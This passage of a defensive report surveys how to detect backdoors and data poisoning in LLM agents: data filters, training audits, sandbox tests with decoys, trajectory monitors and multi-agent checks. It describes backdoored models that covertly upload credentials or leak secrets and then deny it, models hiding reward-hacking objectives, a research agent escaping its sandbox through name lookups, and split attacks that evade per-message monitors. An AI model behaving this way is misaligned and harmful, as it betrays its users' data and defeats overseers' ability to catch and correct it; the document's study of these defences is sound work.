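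Filters also catch far less than 99.9% of poison that looks like ordinary training data. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) mixed 100 poisoned examples, designed to extract private training data, into 5,040 harmless mathematics examples. Three anomaly detectors and a language-model judge detected none of the poisoned examples in most configurations.

*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) tested two filters on poisoned data of the kind that developers use to raise benchmark scores. The first flags text that a language model rates as improbable (high perplexity). While flagging fewer than 5% of clean examples, it caught 2.8% of the poisoned examples on one task and none on two others. The second flags examples that a partly trained model still predicts badly, and it also caught few. Both failed because the poisoned examples had lower perplexity and lower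 prediction error than the clean ones. On two tasks, flagging low prediction error instead would have separated the poisoned examples from the clean ones almost perfectly, but a supplier would have to know in advance to do this.

A language model can also read the training data directly. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained models to favour one politician in secret and then had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate training conversations from 1 to 5 for concern. It read 100 random conversations from each of three training sets:

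| Share of the training set that was poisoned | Conversations rated 5 | Of these, poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 |

Lamerton and Roger conclude that this kind of monitoring is a reliable first line of defence because even one correct flag can start an investigation, but the counts are too small to support much confidence in that. A sample of 100 from the first set should contain about 12 poisoned conversations, so the monitor probably missed more than half of them. It also gave its top rating to two clean conversations in every sample. At that rate of roughly 2%, a million clean conversations would produce about 20,000 false flags. A real attacker would also use far less poison than 3%.

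Some poisoned training data looks harmless when read. In subliminal learning, a model with a certain trait generates such data, and a second model built from the same base acquires the trait by training on it. Banerjee and Aarne know of no method that detects this kind of data, so they want suppliers to record which model generated each synthetic example. They also want copies of the training data that nobody can alter. These would help if an attacker deletes the poisoned data after training, a possibility that *ToxScreen* raises.

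Training data is easier to search once somebody has found a strange behaviour to explain. Banerjee and Aarne describe a case from 2025 in which a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text in public code repositories. They say DeepSeek trained R1 on this text and that users could then bypass the model's safety guardrails. Their source is an account the researcher co-wrote, and Matsuoka's later review found no forensic confirmation of a learned backdoor in any released model. Only DeepSeek could check whether the text was in its training data and, if it was, whether a model trained without it behaves differently.

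### Comparing the model with its earlier versions

Anyone with the weights can scan them, but a developer also has the versions it saved during training. Several scanning methods need a clean model for comparison, and a developer can use these versions to compare the model before and after each stage of fine-tuning. The comparison only shows what that stage changed, so if the poison was in the pretraining data, both versions may have the backdoor and the comparison may miss it.

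A backdoor can also be easier to notice in earlier versions of a model than in the finished one. Lamerton and Roger trained a 7-billion-parameter model to declare its love for a particular politician whenever a prompt contained an odd sentence about a sunset. After 896 training examples, the trigger worked every time. At around 1,024 examples, the model also made the declaration on 21% of inputs without the trigger, but by 16,000 examples this had fallen to 1%. If ordinary prompts produced the declaration at the same rates, a tester would need about 13 prompts to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once in the early version, and about 300 in the later one.

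Banerjee and Aarne recommend running automated tests on every saved version of a model. The developer can do this with some computing time, but customers can't, because they never see those versions.

### Records of who changed the model

Banerjee and Aarne want developers to keep a signed record of each saved version's data sources, settings and test results. Several people should have to approve a release, and someone independent should confirm that the released version is the approved one. The supplier can then regularly hash the weights on its servers and compare the result with the approved hash, ideally through a hardware-enforced channel. This would show whether the version in the finance office's contract is the one replying to its requests, which the office cannot check itself.

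Hashes are less helpful during training because the weights change at every step, leaving no fixed version to compare them with. A developer could save the weights, data batch and random seed at each step, but Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge that the storage needed would probably be a serious obstacle.

The data filters need protection too. An insider who weakens a filter can let poisoned samples through without altering the training data. Banerjee and Aarne suggest planting known malicious samples from time to time and checking that the filter still catches them.

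### Recomputing selected training steps

An insider could also falsify the training record by declaring one batch of data and training on another. Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2025), in *PoTS*, short for Proof-of-Training-Steps, describe a way to catch this. In one training step, the developer starts with weights $W_t$ and adjusts them slightly to reduce the loss $\mathcal L$ on a batch of data $d$. An auditor receives $W_t$, the declared batch and the exact settings, and repeats the step for the last layers only:

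$$W^{(r)}_{\text{audit}}=W^{(r)}_t-\eta\,\nabla_{W^{(r)}}\mathcal L(W_t;d)$$

Here $W^{(r)}$ stands for the weights of those last layers and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the adjustment. The auditor accepts the step if the result is close enough to the weights that the developer reported:

$$\big\|W^{(r)}_{\text{audit}}-W^{(r)}_{\text{reported}}\big\|_2<\epsilon$$

An honest developer's last layers should match the auditor's almost exactly, because both computed the update from the same starting weights and the same batch. Only small differences from hardware arithmetic remain. The auditor repeats honest runs to measure how large these differences get and sets $\epsilon$ accordingly. The check skips the earlier layers, which makes it up to three times faster than the training step.

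Seddik and colleagues tested this check on four models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, fine-tuned on batches that contained backdoor examples while the developer claimed the data was clean. In three of the models, checking the output layer alone revealed the false claim when about 10% of the batch was poisoned. In the fourth, a Llama model, it did so only at 50%. With 10% poison, that model already refused 56% of legitimate requests containing the trigger, so checking only the output layer would miss a working backdoor. Checking a few more layers made 10% poisoning detectable. The check also caught developers who secretly ran one to three extra poisoned steps before reporting.

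The auditor needs the same hardware as the developer, and the check does not suit the common kind of fine-tuning that trains only a small adapter. Nobody has yet shown that it works on large models, in pretraining or in reinforcement learning. The auditor also has to check one step at a time, because over several steps the developer's early layers change while the auditor's stay frozen, and their results begin to differ even when the developer is honest.

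Checking every step would take a lot of work, but an auditor could check a random sample. If the auditor checks 1% of the steps and each check always detects a falsified step, a developer who falsified 100 steps would be caught about 63% of the time, and one who falsified 300 about 95% of the time.

Even a perfect result would show only that the developer trained on the declared data. If the declared batch includes a poisoned web page, the auditor trains on it too and the weights still match. The method can therefore help catch dishonest insiders, but it doesn't protect against the attacker in Hu and colleagues' study, who only publishes text on the web.

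### What deeper access adds to an audit

An audit of the finished model may look for a hidden objective, which is broader than a backdoor. The model pursues a hidden objective in many situations and by different means, so there may be no trigger to reconstruct or fixed output to recognise.

The politician's supporters in Lamerton and Roger's experiment fall in between. The models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, encouraged users to commit violence or sabotage, but only if a user already held extreme views and the act would help that one politician. They did so in about 70% of conversations that met both conditions and in at most 1% of those about other politicians. Lamerton and Roger tried five auditing techniques, including asking the model directly and writing the start of its reply for it. When the auditor did not know the politician's name, every technique failed on every model, even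 if the auditor knew what sort of user activated the behaviour. When the auditor knew the name, the best result was 17%.

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025) tested human auditors with different levels of access to a model. The researchers had trained the model to conceal a reward-hacking objective, which was to get high scores in training by exploiting flaws in the scoring. Three of the four teams found the objective without being told what it was, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) note in *AuditBench*. According to Lamerton and Roger, asking the model directly never revealed the objective under realistic conditions, but methods using sparse autoencoders could.

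This result is encouraging for auditors with access to a model's internals, but it comes from one model and four teams, and the same people cannot repeat the exercise once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the human teams with an automated investigator, run on Claude Haiku 4.5, and had it examine 56 versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. They planted each of 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty, in two ways, and used two kinds of further training to stop the models from disclosing the behaviour.

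The investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses and succeeded if any was right.

| What the investigator had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Raw text completion, with prompts from a second model | 58.0% |
| Making the model write user messages, with prompts from a second model | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of the reply, with prompts from a second model | 51.6% |
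| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
| Shifting the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools do not use the model's internals. But two of them require the auditor to remove or change the chat formatting, which a chat API normally adds itself, and many services do not let a customer write the start of a reply. A supplier could let an outside auditor use all three tools without handing over the weights.

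Tools that used activations helped on only some models. On the easiest group to audit, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With sparse autoencoders, for example, the investigator found a hidden opposition to AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs, compared with 1 of 16 without them. On models with the stronger training against confession, these tools made the investigator slightly worse, partly because it followed false leads. On the hardest group, the average success rate was 22.2%, and no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

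One of the 14 behaviours closely resembles a triggered backdoor. The model gave only positive feedback to users who worked at Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. Ordinary chat rarely revealed this, and none of the activation tools helped. But when the investigator made the model write user messages, it wrote messages from users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the investigator found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on two versions of the model. Microsoft's scanner relies on the same kind of leakage.

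These rates are hard to apply to a real audit. Every model had a planted behaviour and the investigator knew this, so the main results do not show how often it would wrongly flag a clean model. Sheshadri and colleagues also point out that planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that arise gradually in training, though this matters less for backdoors, which are also planted.

### What an outside auditor could do

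An auditor with full access to the weights still cannot do most of these checks. *ToxScreen* considers an auditor who has the weights but neither the training data nor a clean version of the model. Such an auditor can scan the model but cannot review the data, compare saved versions or recompute a training step. A supplier's statement that outsiders audited its model therefore means little unless the supplier also says what it gave them.

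Banerjee and Aarne propose a way to run the red-team tests that Reese and colleagues recommend. Specialists would try to plant a backdoor in an isolated copy of the developer's training system. They would begin with full access and knowledge of the defences, then try again with less. This would measure how often the developer's own checks find a backdoor, which a review of documents cannot do. Banerjee and Aarne are unsure how to test pretraining attacks this way, because later training may remove the backdoor. They propose a government programme that would start with one or two volunteer companies and keep the results classified, so a buyer like the finance office would not see them.

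### Questions for the supplier

The office can still ask for figures when it negotiates its own contract. The most useful are how many backdoors planted as a test the supplier's checks found, and how many clean models they flagged. The planted backdoors should include some that act through tools and leave the reply normal. A supplier may have good reason to keep its filters secret, because an attacker who knows how they work can write poisoned data that gets past them. But the supplier can give the detection rate without describing the filters.

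| Question | What a good answer would establish | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Which training data did you screen, and how much planted poison did the filter catch? | The filter works on the kinds of poison that the supplier tried | Poison of other kinds, and data that looks harmless |
| Where did each data set come from, and which model generated the synthetic data? | The supplier can trace affected models if a source turns out to be hostile | Whether the sources are clean |
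| Which scans did you run, on which saved versions, and what were their detection and false positive rates? | How well the scans find backdoors like those in the test | Unfamiliar triggers, and poison already present in both versions compared |
| Who can change the weights, data or filters, and who must approve a change? | Whether one insider could make a change alone | Poison from the public web, and insiders who work together |
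| How often do you check that the weights and system prompt in service are the approved ones? | The approved version was running at each check | Whether that version has a backdoor |
| Has an independent party recomputed any training steps, and who chose them? | The declared data produced the steps that the auditor checked | Poison in the declared data, and all the other steps |
| What access did outside auditors have, did they look for backdoors, and can we read their report? | What those auditors found or failed to find with that access | Whether they would have found a backdoor, unless someone planted one to test them |

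## Testing the complete agent in a sandbox

Even a supplier that answers all these questions well has checked only the model, not the harness the finance office will run it in. After inspecting each part of the harness, the office should therefore run the complete agent in a sandbox and record what it does.

### Why chat tests miss some backdoors

Haryati and Zychlinski (2026), in *Model-as-a-Trojan*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to send out a secret on the first turn of a conversation, but only if it had a shell, a tool for running commands on a computer. Without the shell, the model only answered the user, so a tester who questioned it in a chat window would have seen an ordinary assistant. With the shell, it leaked the secret and then answered normally. When the researchers asked what it had run, its answers disclosed nothing in ten trials.

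A date can trigger a backdoor. Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, fine-tuned models of 4 and 8 billion parameters as coding agents. When the system prompt gave the year as 2026, the agents made the tool call the user needed and a second one that uploaded the user's credentials. They did this on at least 99.6% of requests with that date, and at temperature zero their replies never mentioned the upload. The backdoored 8-billion-parameter models had average scores within a point of the original's across 18 standard tests. Four tests of safety and factual accuracy did not reliably separate the backdoored models from clean ones.

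Besides tools and dates, a trigger can be something that builds up over several turns, as Matsuoka notes. A formula from Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *BackdoorAgent*, shows how this happens:

$$x_{t+1}=x_t\cup\{p_t,\,m_t,\,o_t\}$$

Here $x_t$ is the text the model reads at step $t$, $p_t$ is the plan it writes, $m_t$ is what it retrieves from memory, and $o_t$ is a tool's reply. The plan, the retrieved memory and the reply all become part of the text for the next step. The model could therefore receive half of a trigger, such as a supplier's name, in an email and the other half, such as an unusual amount, in an invoice ten steps later. A test that sends single messages never creates this situation.

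### Building the sandbox

The office starts with an exact copy of its production harness, including the model version, system prompt, tool names and descriptions, permissions, memory settings and limits on text length. A simplified copy would be easier to build but might leave out the trigger. Only the systems behind the tools should change. The mail tool, for example, keeps its name and description but delivers to a fake mail server.

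The office then replaces all real data and credentials with decoys, such as invented clients, invoices and passwords. Each decoy contains a unique marker, which the office changes for every run. If a marker turns up in outgoing traffic, the office knows which decoy leaked and in which run. An agent may encode data before sending it, so the office should also search for the markers in common encodings. Someone should also read any outgoing message that has no clear purpose in the task.

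Haryati and Zychlinski describe another alarm, which goes off when anyone tries to log in with a decoy password, however the password leaked. In a sealed sandbox, though, the attacker never receives the password, so this alarm can only go off if the agent itself tries to use it.

The decoys should look ordinary. *ToxScreen* warned about triggers that depend on a model's awareness of its situation, and a password called "TEST" in an empty mailbox would make the test obvious.

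The sandbox should route outgoing connections to simulated services that give plausible replies and record everything they receive. Blocking all traffic is simpler, but an agent whose first request fails may never reach the step where it would misbehave.

Name lookups need special care because an agent can leak data through them. Before connecting to a website, a program requests the site's numerical address from a name server. Many sandboxes that block other traffic still let these requests out, and the requested names can contain the data. Haryati and Zychlinski recommend a name server that answers only for approved names and logs every request. In their experiment, such a server stopped the leak, and the refused requests in its log revealed the attempt. They point out that an attempt will go unnoticed unless someone reads the log or sets an alert.

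This gap matters even when an agent has no backdoor. Haryati and Zychlinski cite a September 2026 report by OpenAI about a research agent that nobody had trained to misbehave. The agent found that name lookups still worked in its sandbox and used them to reach an outside chatbot.

The office should check for leaks in the network log instead of relying on what the agent's commands report. In 5 of the 25 runs in which Haryati and Zychlinski expected a leak, the command timed out without reporting success, although the request had already gone out. When the name server refused every request, the command reported success anyway.

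### Choosing the conditions

The finance office might vary six conditions, with five values for each:

| Condition | Values |
|---|---|
| Date | Today, end of the quarter, in six months, next year, in three years |
| Access to the shared folder | None, read one file, read everything, read and write, share with others |
| Extra tool | None, calendar, web browser, translator, shell |
| Agent's memory | Empty, one week of notes, one month, six months, one year |
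| Subject of the email | Supplier dispute, tax, travel claim, payroll, audit |
| Reply from the invoice tool | Normal, no match, error message, foreign-language invoice, very long document |

There are $5^6=15{,}625$ possible combinations, too many to run if each takes several minutes and someone has to check the result. However, 25 runs are enough to include every pair of values from different conditions. To choose them, the office numbers the values of each condition from 0 to 4. It lets $a$ and $b$ each take every value from 0 to 4 and sets the six conditions to

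$$(a,\; b,\; a+b,\; a+2b,\; a+3b,\; a+4b) \bmod 5$$

where "mod 5" means the remainder after division by 5. Any two of these six numbers are enough to work out $a$ and $b$, so a given pair of values can occur in only one run. Two conditions have 25 pairs of values between them, so the 25 runs must contain each pair exactly once. For example, exactly one run has both the shell tool and the end of the quarter.

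The 25 runs are much less likely to activate a trigger that needs specific values for more than two conditions. Any three conditions have 125 combinations of values, and the runs cover 25 of them, or 20%. For four conditions, they cover 4%.

Covering every combination of three values takes at least 125 runs, and a similar construction does it in exactly that number. If the office can do that many, this larger set is a better choice than repeating the smaller one five times. Each pair of values appears in five runs either way, which matters if the backdoor does not activate every time, but the larger set also includes every combination of three values once.

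Neither set can find a trigger that is not in the table. If the latest date in the table is in 2029, testing more combinations of the listed values will not reveal a backdoor that activates only when the year is 2031. It also will not reveal a trigger that requires two subjects in one email, because each run has only one subject. Pairs of subjects need their own test emails, as described earlier for API tests.

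Haryati and Zychlinski think tests should at least vary the available tools, the turn of the conversation and the wording of the prompt. They learned this when one of their own checks initially passed a model whose behaviour depended on the wording of the system prompt, because they had tried only one style of prompt.

The office should restore the sandbox to the same saved state before each run, so that notes the agent writes in one run cannot affect the next. But some tests should keep the agent's memory between sessions, because otherwise the office would miss a rule that one message plants in memory and a later message activates.

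### Comparing actions instead of answers

For each run, the office needs the full trajectory, the recorded sequence of the agent's reasoning, actions and tool results, because completing the task is weak evidence that the agent did nothing else. Feng and colleagues used AgentPoison to attack a Claude Sonnet 4.5 coding agent through its memory, and the attack succeeded 86.5% of the time. The agent completed 85.4% of its tasks under attack and 75.8% without it, so a release test that measured only task success would have scored the compromised agent higher.

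The comparison should therefore cover which tools the agent called, in what order, with what data and to which destinations. Agents vary from run to run even under the same setup, so the office first repeats the normal setup perhaps ten times to measure this variation. It then looks for actions that appear under only one condition and can't be explained by this variation or the user's request. An extra search for an invoice may be harmless, but an extra message to an address that appears nowhere in the task needs an explanation.

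This comparison assumes that the whole harmful act appears in one trajectory, which may not be true if several agents each carry out part of it.

### Where to put the test inputs

Feng and colleagues tested seven published attacks on agents for question answering, coding, web browsing and driving. They grouped the attacks by whether they changed the agent's planning, its memory or the results from its tools. The table gives the average attack success rate for each group.

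| Model family | Planning | Memory | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 43.6% | 78.0% | 60.3% |
| Claude | 10.4% | 54.8% | 23.1% |
| Gemini | 39.5% | 75.4% | 49.0% |
| Qwen | 35.4% | 55.5% | 54.5% |
| DeepSeek | 27.8% | 38.9% | 42.2% |

The GPT figures are averages of the attack success rates for two GPT models on three of the four tasks. They don't measure how many steps a trigger survived, although the paper's abstract describes them as the share of attacks in which the trigger "persisted". The comparison between groups is also rough, because it depends on which attacks the team chose. For instance, with GPT-5 mini as a coding agent, one of the two tool attacks succeeded 79% of the time and the other 4%.

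Still, memory attacks were the most successful in four of the five families. The office should therefore put test material in the agent's notes and tool results as well as in the user's messages.

The averages in the table also leave out the web agent. The planning attack had its lowest average success rate against Claude, at 10.4%, but it succeeded 97.4% of the time when Claude Sonnet 4.5 ran the web agent. The GPT model on that task resisted each attack at least 91% of the time. A model that resists an attack in one harness may therefore fail in another, so a published average can't replace a test of the office's own agent.

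Feng and colleagues also tested whether token probabilities could reveal a compromised agent. They adapted CleanGen, a method that looks for tokens to which a backdoored model gives unusually high probability. On average, the tokens of the attacker's target were only slightly more probable than others, and the difference was inconsistent between tasks. They attribute this to the fact that a malicious effect can appear several steps after its cause, mixed with ordinary reasoning, retrieved notes and tool results.

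There may also be a simpler reason. Most of these attacks changed the model's input, not its weights, so the model had not memorised a target that it would produce with unusual confidence. The study, which the team calls preliminary, does not rule out such a signal in an agent whose weights contain the backdoor.

### Automatic detectors for trajectories

Reading 125 trajectories is slow, so an office may want a program that flags the suspicious ones. *Cross-LLM Generalization of Behavioral Backdoor Detection in AI Agent Supply Chains* (Sanna, 2025) tested such detectors on 1,198 trajectories from six models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Half of the trajectories were backdoored. Each detector used 51 measurements, such as the time per step, the number of files read and the variety of tool sequences.

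A detector trained on one model's trajectories was right 92.7% of the time on new trajectories from the same model. On trajectories from the other five models, its accuracy averaged 49.2%, no better than chance. When Sanna trained one detector on trajectories from all six models and included the identity of the source model as an input, accuracy was 90.6%.

The model's identity seems to have contributed little to this recovery, since a detector trained on all six models without that information was already right 89.8% of the time. Both detectors were trained on examples from every model they were tested on, so the 90.6% does not measure how well the method works on a new model.

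The study also doesn't show how well the method detects backdoors in weights, because Sanna did not train any backdoored models. For half of the attack types, Sanna put three to five malicious examples in the agent's system prompt and called this data poisoning. For the rest, Sanna replaced the agent's tools with compromised versions. Each backdoored trajectory had to differ from the clean average by more than one standard deviation on at least two measurements, but with 51 measurements, most clean trajectories would probably meet that standard too.

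The drop in accuracy between models may partly reflect differences in the suppliers' hardware. Half of the ten timing measurements varied greatly from model to model, and Sanna could not tell how much of this came from the models' behaviour and how much from the speed of their servers. The office would do better to build a detector from its own agent's normal runs and leave out timing, or at least rebuild the detector after every change of model or supplier.

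False alarms would be common in daily use. Sanna considers 10,000 sessions a day, of which 1% are backdoored. The detector would catch about 93 of the 100 backdoored sessions but also flag about 700 clean ones, so fewer than one alarm in eight would be real.

### Raising the temperature

Pallakonda and colleagues found that their date-triggered agents misbehaved more often without the date when sampled at a high temperature. They gave the agents 1,000 ordinary requests without the trigger, ten times at each of several temperatures. At temperature zero, the agents made the malicious call on at most 0.6% of requests. At temperature 2.0, where the choice of tokens is far more random, the rate was between 2.1% and 4.1%, depending on the model. Clean models trained on the same tasks never made the call in 12,000 trials.

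The team flags a model if it makes the malicious call on more than 0.5% of 3,000 requests at temperature 2.0. This rule flagged all six backdoored models and neither of the clean ones. If a model makes the call on 2% of requests, and each request is independent, about 150 requests would give a 95% chance of seeing the call at least once.

The main weakness is that Pallakonda and colleagues searched the output for the exact address they had planted, while a real tester would have to recognise an unknown malicious call among many mistaken ones. One of the larger models made the right tool call only 69% of the time at temperature 2.0, down from 90% at temperature zero. The office could narrow the search to calls that send data to an address outside the task, but nobody has measured how well that would work.

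The experiment also tested only one trigger and one malicious command, on models of two sizes from the same family. An API may not allow such a high temperature. The office can then use the highest setting available and send more requests, though at temperature 1.0 each of the six models made the malicious call on at most about 1% of requests.

### Checking each tool call

The same study tested a monitor that inspects tool calls before they run. A small classifier first labels each call safe, warning or critical in about four milliseconds. If the label is critical, a language model reads the conversation and decides whether the user's request justifies the call. The monitor needs no access to the agent's weights, so the finance office could use it with a proprietary model.

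Pallakonda and colleagues tested several versions on 10,007 calls:

| Version | Malicious calls caught | Legitimate calls wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 100% | 16.35% |
| With a 2-billion-parameter judge | 100% | 1.73% |
| With GPT-5 nano as the judge | 100% | 0.67% |
| With a 0.8-billion-parameter judge | 99.94% | 0.73% |

Every malicious call contained the same command, so the 100% detection rate shows that the monitor detected this command in many different conversations, but not how many other commands it would detect. The false positive rates are more informative because the legitimate calls covered thousands of different commands. These were all shell commands, though, so the office would need to measure the rate again on mail and invoice tools.

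The smallest judge overruled the classifier on two malicious calls, so adding it made detection slightly worse. In a sandbox, the office can use a larger, slower judge because no user is waiting. If the office's 125 runs made 20 calls each, a false positive rate of 1.73% would produce about 43 false alarms, few enough for a person to check all of them.

Like the live checks described earlier, the monitor finds nothing if no run contains the trigger, so it can't replace the search through different conditions.

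### Checking that the trigger reached the model

A run tests a condition only if the model receives it. The harness changes much of the text before it reaches the model. It may keep only the latest messages, summarise older ones or cut a long document to fit a limit. Suppose the invoice tool returns 3,000 tokens and the harness passes on only the first 2,000. A trigger phrase in the last paragraph would never reach the model, so the agent would behave normally and the log would show a clean result.

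This error can also make a defence look effective. The success rate a tester measures is

$$\text{measured rate}=\text{share of triggers delivered}\times\text{success rate after delivery}$$

If a backdoor activates 95% of the time when the model sees the trigger, but the harness delivers only 20% of the triggers, the measured rate is 19%. A tester who doesn't know that the harness deleted most of the triggers might conclude that the model, or some new safeguard, resists the attack. The same backdoor would still activate 95% of the time in a shorter conversation, where the trigger reaches the model.

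To avoid this, the office should save the text after each stage of processing and check that the condition is still there. With an open-weight model, the last saved version should be the exact tokens the model receives. With a proprietary model, the office can save only what its harness sends, and the supplier may shorten that text further before it reaches the model.

Searching a summary for the trigger's exact words is not always enough. A summary can drop a phrase but keep its meaning, which would remove a trigger made of fixed words but perhaps not one based on a topic. Someone therefore needs to read the summaries, at least when testing for triggers such as the email's topic.

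The office can check the whole sandbox setup by planting a harmless rule of its own. For example, it could add a note to the agent's memory telling it to mark travel claims as urgent after a certain date. If comparing trajectories does not reveal this behaviour, the sandbox needs fixing before the office can rely on its clean results.

When a condition does not reach the model, the office should record the run as untested and repeat it with a shorter conversation or with the condition placed elsewhere. Otherwise the office will overestimate its coverage. In the 25-run set, the very long document appears in five runs, each pairing it with one value of each of the other five conditions. If the harness cuts out the relevant part of the document every time, 25 of the 375 pairs remain untested.

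## Testing several agents together

The finance agent already shares a memory with the purchasing department's agent. Suppose it will also exchange messages with a billing agent that a supplier runs on its own servers and with a payment agent that prepares bank transfers. All four agents could pass the tests described so far and still do harm together.

The office cannot open the billing agent, and the supplier can change its model, instructions or tools overnight.

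Messages can also carry a trigger from one agent to another. The billing agent might write a certain phrase only in the notes of overdue invoices, and the finance agent would then read it, even though no tester had thought to type it. Reese and colleagues warn that weaknesses can spread through the channels agents use to communicate. *TAMAS* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on multi-agent systems, found that a little text inserted into a tool's output or another agent's reply could easily change the course of a conversation. Some agents said that a request might be malicious and then carried it out anyway, so the office shouldn't treat a warning in the transcript as a safeguard.

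An attacker can also split harmful content among agents so that no agent holds all of it. *Conjunctive Prompt Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Arif, Lou and Zheng, 2026) found that existing defences, including safety classifiers and restrictions on tools, did not reliably stop attacks in which each component looked harmless by itself.

### Questioning an agent from outside

*The Adaptive Interrogator* (Khan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to test agents like the billing agent through conversation alone. Its Conversational Trojan Unmasking System (CTUS) borrows from social deduction games, in which players talk to work out who is secretly on the opposing team.

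CTUS adds a "Judge" agent, which sends conversational probes to the other agents and improves them with an evolutionary algorithm that scores a pool of candidate probes, discards the weakest and makes new ones by altering or combining the best. The aim is to find a conversation that makes a backdoored agent reveal itself without alerting the benign agents. Because the probes are conversations, CTUS may activate triggers that build up over several turns, which a list of single prompts would miss.

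An evolutionary search for a trigger can make progress only if partly correct guesses score better than entirely wrong ones. Many of the backdoors that Bullwinkel and colleagues planted responded to fragments of their triggers, so a search could get closer to the full trigger step by step. If a backdoor responds only to the exact trigger, all wrong guesses score equally badly and the search is little better than random guessing.

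The time a search takes depends on the size of the pool and the number of rounds. For example, 20 probes of five turns each over ten rounds would need 1,000 replies from each agent questioned, or about 17 minutes per agent at one reply a second. A search of this size would be practical even if the office had to repeat it several times.

Khan and colleagues tested CTUS on Llama 2 and 3, Gemma and Mistral models. The triggers were words, sentence structures or meanings, and another type of attack used RLHF, the stage of training that relies on human ratings. The researchers report detection rates of "up to 100% in specific configurations" and negligible false positives on benign systems. The 100% figure describes the best combinations of model, attack and set-up, but a buyer who doesn't know what kind of trigger to expect needs the average and worst results. All the models are from open-weight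 families, so the results may not carry over to a commercial agent.

A "negligible" error rate also needs a number, because the chance of at least one error grows with the number of agents. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of clean agents, and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one agent in about 8% of clean four-agent systems.

The rule for flagging an agent must allow the judge to flag none. *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Hop-by-Hop Task Decomposition* (2026) includes prompts that tell a judge to name one agent even if none looks malicious. Such a prompt may help find which agent caused a known failure, but in screening it would produce a false positive in every clean system. Before relying on any judge, the office should test it on a group of agents it trusts and on the same group with one backdoor planted.

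### Checking whether the reasoning supports the answer

In *PeerGuard*, Fan and Li (2025) have the agents check one another. They argue that a backdoor is a shortcut from the trigger to the attacker's answer, so if a backdoored agent has to write out its reasoning, that reasoning may point to a different answer from the one it gives.

In the first round, two agents answer the same question using a template that makes them assess every option before choosing. In the second, each agent checks the other's response for a contradiction between the reasoning and the final answer. In the third, each revises its answer in light of the other's comments. In one example, both agents explained that gravity keeps the planets in orbit, ruled out electrical force, and then chose the letter for electrical force. Each noticed the contradiction in the other's response.

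Fan and Li tested GPT-4o and the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on four sets of multiple-choice questions. The backdoored agents were meant to answer C whenever a question contained the letters "cf". Without the defence, they did so more than 90% of the time. The table gives the results when one of the two agents had the backdoor.

| Question set | GPT-4o: triggered answers caught | GPT-4o: clean partner wrongly flagged | Llama 3: triggered answers caught | Llama 3: clean partner wrongly flagged |
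|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (57 subjects) | 79.7% | 5.3% | 84.8% | 3.1% |
| CSQA (common sense) | 86.2% | 1.8% | 86.4% | 2.2% |
| ARC, easy | 94.9% | 0.5% | 96.0% | 0.5% |
| ARC, challenge | 90.9% | 3.2% | 91.7% | 1.9% |

The template greatly affected how many triggered answers the check caught. When the agents were told only to think step by step, it caught between 39% and 77% of them.

The method worked about as well when both agents had the backdoor, with detection rates of 77% to 97%. But the attacker's instructions only told each agent how to answer questions containing the trigger, and did not tell it to cover for its partner. Two agents with a shared aim might approve each other's reasoning, which could make the backdoor harder to detect.

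A bigger limitation is that Fan and Li put the backdoor in the prompt and left the weights unchanged. An attacker who trains a model could include examples whose reasoning supports the wrong answer, leaving no contradiction to find. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) similarly warns that a compromised agent may record misleading reasoning to hide its intent.

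PeerGuard would also miss the folder-copying agent, because its reply is correct and probably agrees with its reasoning. The office could adapt the method by asking the second agent whether each tool call follows from the user's request, much as Pallakonda and colleagues' monitor does. Fan and Li did not test this, and their experiments with other agent frameworks also used only two agents. Like other live checks, PeerGuard can detect a backdoor only if a test input contains the trigger.

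### When every message looks harmless

All these checks assume that some agent says or does something suspicious. Hu and Wang (2026), in *When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm*, studied attacks that divide a harmful program among several agents' messages. They proved a limit on what any monitor can do if it reads one message at a time:

$$\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}\ \le\ \text{TV}\big(P_{\text{ben}},P_{\text{att}}\big)\ \le\ \varepsilon$$

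TPR is the share of attack messages that the monitor flags, and FPR is the share of ordinary messages that it flags. $P_{\text{ben}}$ and $P_{\text{att}}$ are the distributions of ordinary and attack messages as the monitor sees them. TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap.

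This holds because the probability that a monitor flags a message cannot differ between the two distributions by more than their total variation distance. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.02 and the office accepts a 5% false positive rate, no monitor that reads single messages can flag more than 7% of the attack messages, however capable its model is.

A split attack is much harder to detect when its pieces look like ordinary tool results. Hu and Wang tested the detector supplied with AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, and it recognised the pieces of a crudely divided attack with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.84. For pieces that looked ordinary, the AUROC fell to about 0.50, which is chance. Joining the pieces into one long text did not help, but checking whether they could fit together in some order separated attacks from normal traffic perfectly.

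Hu and Wang then ran the disguised attack on four open models, 50 times each. It succeeded in 58% to 100% of runs, with or without monitors that read each message on its own. For one of these models, the table shows how many of 50 attacks each broader check blocked.

| What the check could use | Attacks blocked out of 50 |
|---|---|
| All the pieces, but not the encoding | 0 |
| Standard decoding programs | 0 |
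| Another language model's guesses at the hidden content | 6 |
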